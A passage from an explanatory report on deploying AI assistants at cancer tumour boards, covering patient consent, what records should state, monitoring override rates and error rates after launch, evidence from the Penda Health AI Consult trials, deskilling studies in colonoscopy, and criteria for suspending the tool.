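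Letting the patient decide was the most common answer to the question about disagreement, though fewer than half of oncologists chose it. This is a good answer when both treatments are reasonable and the choice depends on what the patient values. But if the AI lacked a decisive fact, the patient should not have to resolve an error that the clinicians had already found. The answers on legal responsibility are oncologists' views of what is right, and a court could still hold the physician liable.

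The survey began about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so many respondents probably had a narrower prediction tool in mind. The newer surveys from Luxembourg and the Association of Cancer Care Centers show that many cancer professionals have since used AI, but they don't provide comparable data on consent and disagreement. The 81.4% is best read as a view from before language models entered clinical work.

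Hospitals should at least tell all patients, in the usual information about the tumour board, that the board uses AI and that clinicians make the recommendation. The treating clinician should add a personal explanation when the AI's advice changed the plan, or when a disagreement leaves the patient with a real choice. Asking for a signature each time would add paperwork without helping patients understand much more. If patients may refuse the use of AI, the hospital must be able to prepare their cases without it.

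### What the record should state

A note that reads "AI output reviewed by clinician" is nearly useless because it does not show what the AI advised, who checked it or whether it changed anything. The entry below continues the example of the 74-year-old with colon cancer, using invented names and dates.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Board assistant 4.1, with model version and prompt number. Ran on 9 March 2027, before the meeting. |
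| What it received | Operation note, pathology report, CT report, referral letter without the suggested treatment. No diabetes clinic letters. |
| What it advised | Chemotherapy with oxaliplatin, because only nine lymph nodes were examined. Full answer attached. |
| What people checked | Dr Weiss confirmed the node count in the original report. Dr Lang confirmed numb feet with the patient. |
| Board's view before seeing the advice | Observation. |
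| Final recommendation | A fluoropyrimidine or observation. No oxaliplatin. Dr Weiss to look for more nodes. |
| Reason | The board had overlooked the node count. Oxaliplatin could worsen the existing nerve damage. |
| Dissent | None. |
| What the patient was told | Dr Lang explained both options on 16 March, said that an AI program had pointed out the node count, and explained why the board advised against its drug. |
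| Patient's decision | Observation. Dr Lang responsible for follow-up. |

The coordinator can fill in the first three items automatically. The board supplies the next five at the meeting, and the treating clinician adds the last two after speaking to the patient. For most patients, the entry needs only the version, the stored answer, the name of the person who checked the summary and a note that the board's decision matched the AI's answer. If the tool only summarised the record, the entry should make that clear, because readers might otherwise assume its output also supported the treatment.

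The recorded reason for a decision should name a fact that a reviewer can confirm, such as "the patient has numb feet, which the file does not mention", rather than just cite "clinical judgement". Clinicians should write the reason at the meeting and date anything they add later, because an explanation written after a complaint is much less credible.

Some clinicians may worry that recording rejected advice will help a patient sue them, and it could if the advice was right and the board had no good reason to dismiss it. But the supplier's logs may contain the advice anyway, and a note made at the time is usually the best evidence that the board considered it seriously. Leaving rejected advice out of the record would also hide cases the board could learn from.

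The record should include any other AI that influenced the recommendation. If a surgeon asked a chatbot about the patient the evening before the meeting, the surgeon's "view before seeing the advice" is misleading unless the surgeon discloses this, because the view was not independent of AI. If the surgeon pasted patient data into a tool the hospital has not approved, there may also be a data protection breach to report.

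The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the AI system logs they control for at least six months. That is too short for cancer care, where a recurrence or late radiation injury may appear years after the meeting. The assistant's advice and the board's reasons belong in the patient's record, and the hospital should keep them as long as the rest of that record.

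## Checking the tool and the clinicians after introduction

Each written record explains the decision about one patient. By analysing several hundred records together, a hospital can find out whether the assistant still gives good advice and whether the board still checks it. The results of a test done before introduction soon go out of date, because suppliers update their models and people change their habits as they get used to a tool.

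### What to log for each case

The coordinator should store these items in a format that software can count: the model version, the AI's advice, the board's first view, the final decision and the reason for any change. The coordinator should also record whether the clinicians saw the advice, which is easy to forget. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the death of an infant at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that had just introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had issued several urgent alerts about the child's breathing. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet display alerts reliably or track who acknowledged them.

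Most patterns in the log have both a harmless and a worrying explanation.

| Pattern | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board almost never overrides the AI | The tool is very good, or the cases are easy | Members have stopped checking | Specialists review a sample without the AI |
| The board often overrides the AI | The AI lacks facts that the board has | Members dismiss good advice | Outside specialists grade the rejected advice |
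| The board's first views move closer to the AI's over several months | Members have learned from the tool | Members look at the advice before the meeting | Ask them, and hold some meetings without the tool |
| Disagreements suddenly increase | An unusual group of patients | The supplier has changed the model | Re-run a fixed set of test cases |

### When the board almost never overrides the AI

The override rate is the share of cases in which the board's final decision differs from the AI's advice. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals both have an override rate of 1%. Each picks 100 recent cases at random and asks specialists who have not seen the AI's advice to choose a treatment based on the same documents. Other specialists then judge every disagreement without knowing which plan came from the AI.

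| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Board overrode the AI | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Reviewers chose a different plan from the AI's | 6 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| The AI's plan was wrong | 1 | 9 |
| The board had followed the wrong plan | 0 | 8 |

Hospital A had a good tool, and its board overrode the AI about as often as it should have. At Hospital B, eight patients got a wrong plan that specialists working without the AI avoided. No one could tell the two hospitals apart from the override rate alone.

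The reviewers should preferably come from another hospital, since close colleagues share the board's habits. They also need any facts mentioned only at the meeting, such as the patient's frailty, or they will disagree with sound decisions. If a decisive fact is missing from the documents, the reviewers and the AI will make the same mistake, so somebody should check the original record for a few of the cases.

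A board that records its decision before seeing the AI's answer can use its own log to spot possible over-reliance earlier. If its first views differ from the AI's advice in 20% of cases but its final decisions differ in only 1%, the board gives way nearly every time they disagree. Whether it is right to do so depends on the quality of the advice.

### The rule of three

Serious errors should be rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that makes a serious error in 3% of cases therefore has a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰), or about one in 20, of showing none in a 100-case review. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out when this chance falls below 5%, so a review of n cases that finds no serious errors rules out rates above roughly 3 ÷ n. This is the rule of three, the rule of thumb from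 the local test.

| Cases reviewed, no serious error found | Highest rate still plausible | Time needed at two cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15 weeks |
| 100 | 3% | About a year |
| 300 | 1% | About three years |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | More than 14 years |

A board that reviews two cases a week would need about three years to show that a model's error rate is below 1%, and few models stay in use unchanged for that long. Several hospitals that use the same version could pool their reviews.

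Before Penda developed the current version of its assistant, its quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases, of which 99 had enough documentation, and found no unsafe advice. In a later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the newer version's most urgent alerts and judged 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. The versions and samples differ, so the later result does not prove the first check wrong. But if a tool had an error rate of 1.1%, a check of 99 cases would still find no errors about one time in three.

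The rule applies only to a random sample. The hospital should also review every reported incident and every case in which the AI's advice changed the plan, because it will probably find more errors there. But it can't use those cases to estimate the overall error rate.

### What changes after launch

The supplier may replace the model, or change the prompt or search software around it, which can alter the advice without changing how the tool looks. The hospital can also change the tool's performance without meaning to. At Penda, the assistant slowed down as more clinicians used it at once, and its answers came too late to be useful. Staff discovered this only by watching clinicians at work, and engineers then rewrote the software.

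New drug approvals and revised guidelines can make correct advice wrong overnight. Someone on the board should keep a list of these changes for each cancer and ask the assistant a test question about each change. If a new drug has become standard and the assistant still recommends the old one, the board needs to know before its next meeting.

The mix of patients may also change. Suppose the AI gives good advice in 90% of routine cases and 70% of complex ones. If complex cases make up 20% of the list, it gives good advice in 86% of all cases. If the hospital takes routine patients off the discussion list, as NHS England recommends, and the complex share rises to 60%, the figure falls to 78% even though the software is the same. The hospital should therefore report results separately for routine and complex cases.

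Staff may not notice through ordinary use that a tool performs poorly. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals had already deployed when it scored 0.63 in an independent evaluation, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Re-testing on a fixed set of cases

When the model, prompt or guideline collection changes, the hospital should test the new version on a fixed set of perhaps 100 past cases before clinicians see its advice. Most cases should be typical of the board's patients, and the rest should contain known traps, such as an old course of radiotherapy recorded in a scanned letter, an untested biomarker or too few examined lymph nodes. Outside specialists should list the acceptable plans for each case.

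Both versions should answer every case three times, as in the local test. The hospital then has to compare the answers case by case. If the old version was right in 85 cases and the new one in 87, the new one may have corrected nine wrong answers and got seven wrong that were previously right. If one of those seven answers now fails to account for earlier radiotherapy, the hospital has good reason to refuse the update despite the better total.

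When a guideline changes, the specialists have to revise the acceptable plans in the test set, or a model that follows the new guideline will lose marks. The hospital should not give the cases to the supplier, who could tune the software to them. Running ten of the cases every week can also reveal a change that the supplier did not announce. A fixed set cannot detect a change in the patients, so the hospital still needs the random sample of current cases.

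### Two studies of an assistant in live use

Penda's assistant, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without displaying them.

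Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In relative terms, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

The physicians rated the notes, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in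 the analysis.

Shadow mode let Penda check whether clinicians acted on the alerts by counting the visits that ended with a red signal unresolved. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. After Penda coached its clinicians and told each one how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. A tumour board should measure this too, but without ranking clinicians, because those who know that the hospital counts their unresolved alerts have a reason to comply even with wrong ones.

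*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the later trial, in which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes. They randomly assigned clinicians, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool (cluster randomisation). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses.

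| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, failures were slightly more common with the tool. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients, though experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

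### What transfers to cancer care

The percentages from Penda do not apply to tumour boards. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and an internship, and they work alone. Specialists at a tumour board probably make fewer errors that a general-purpose model can catch, and the treatments are more complicated.

In Cancerworld, the oncologist Amil Družić argues that oncology should learn from Penda's method, including its alerts at the moment of decision and its active introduction of the tool. AI Consult's order of events is also worth copying. It reacts to what a clinician has already written, much as a board-first assistant does.

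A hospital with several tumour boards could introduce the tool to half of them, chosen at random, and run it silently for the rest. Outside specialists would rate a blinded sample of decisions from both groups. Survival would be the best outcome measure, but a board with 1,500 patients a year will not detect a small difference in it, especially across many cancers. Delays, treatment changes after the meeting and serious errors in the sampled decisions are more realistic measures. The raters should judge the treatment itself, not how fully the board documented it, since longer notes may have raised the scores at Penda.

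### Whether clinicians lose skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of skill through regular use of AI, comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

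The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. In the same later period, colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also fewer than before AI was introduced, as one would expect if something besides skill had changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

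Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

| | Before AI | Without AI, during the AI period | With AI | After removal of the AI |
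|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | Not measured | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | Not measured | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because it appeared while doctors were still using AI on other days. But their study could have missed a real loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

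A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors also found no decline in their performance without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates kept improving in colonoscopies without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The doctors' added experience over three years could have masked some loss of skill. Budzyń and two co-authors have since described their own study as hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

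In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only if an institution lets doctors lose the skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling periods with the AI switched off.

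No study appears to have measured loss of skill at tumour boards, and spotting a polyp is very different from choosing a treatment. Board-first meetings keep members practised at making treatment decisions, but less so at reading long records, because the presenter usually starts from the AI's summary. A hospital could have clinicians prepare one randomly chosen meeting in ten without AI and compare the omissions and final plans with those from other meetings. This would also keep the board ready to work when the software is down.

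### Trainees at the tumour board

Trainees often learn by preparing cases, and they may never learn a skill if the AI does the work for them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling and distinguishes it from mis-skilling, in which people learn something wrong from the AI's errors. A trainee who never reads eight years of notes may not learn where to look for an old radiotherapy dose. Part of the 13.6 minutes per patient that oncology fellows saved at the Mayo Clinic would have been spent on such reading.

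The evidence on whether clinicians learn from AI is mixed. Inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using AI, but after it was removed they did no better than before they had used it, after adjustment for the patients they saw. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts and hardly changed among the others. Those who saw the alerts may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes that the software doesn't flag.

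Trainees should therefore write some summaries and treatment plans themselves before opening the AI's version, then go through the differences with a supervisor. Early in training, they could do this for every case they present. This takes longer, and the hospital should leave out that extra time when it calculates what the tool saves.

### When to suspend the tool

The hospital should agree on when it would suspend the tool before launch, while nobody depends on it. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the tool at any time. A tumour board needs a simpler arrangement, such as a named clinician with the authority to stop the tool immediately and a deputy to cover absences.

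| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The tool mixes up two patients' records or loses documents | Stop every function |
| A patient suffers serious harm and the AI may have contributed | Stop the function involved until someone has reviewed the case |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Stop until the new version passes the fixed test |
| The tool still follows an outdated guideline | Stop treatment proposals for that cancer |
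| Serious errors in the random sample exceed the agreed number | Stop treatment proposals for all cancers |
| Blinded review finds that the board follows wrong advice | Withhold proposals while members practise on past cases with known errors |
| Nobody has time to check the summaries | Prepare the meeting without the tool |

The agreed number of serious errors involves a trade-off. Suppose the hospital accepts a rate of 1% and reviews 100 random cases.

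| Suspend after | Chance of suspension if the true rate is 1% | Chance of suspension if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 serious errors | 26% | 81% |
| 4 serious errors | 2% | 35% |

Waiting for four errors avoids nearly all false alarms, but it misses a tripled error rate about two times in three. A false alarm means a few weeks of preparing cases by hand, as the board did before it had the tool. Two errors is therefore the better limit for most hospitals. The board has to maintain its manual procedure anyway, because a supplier can withdraw a product, as happened with Watson for Oncology.

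Before putting the tool back into use, the hospital should find out what went wrong, run the fixed test again and run the tool for a few weeks without showing its output to the board. It should also search the log for patients whose cases went through the faulty version. If their treatment is still under way, the board should discuss them again without the AI's advice.
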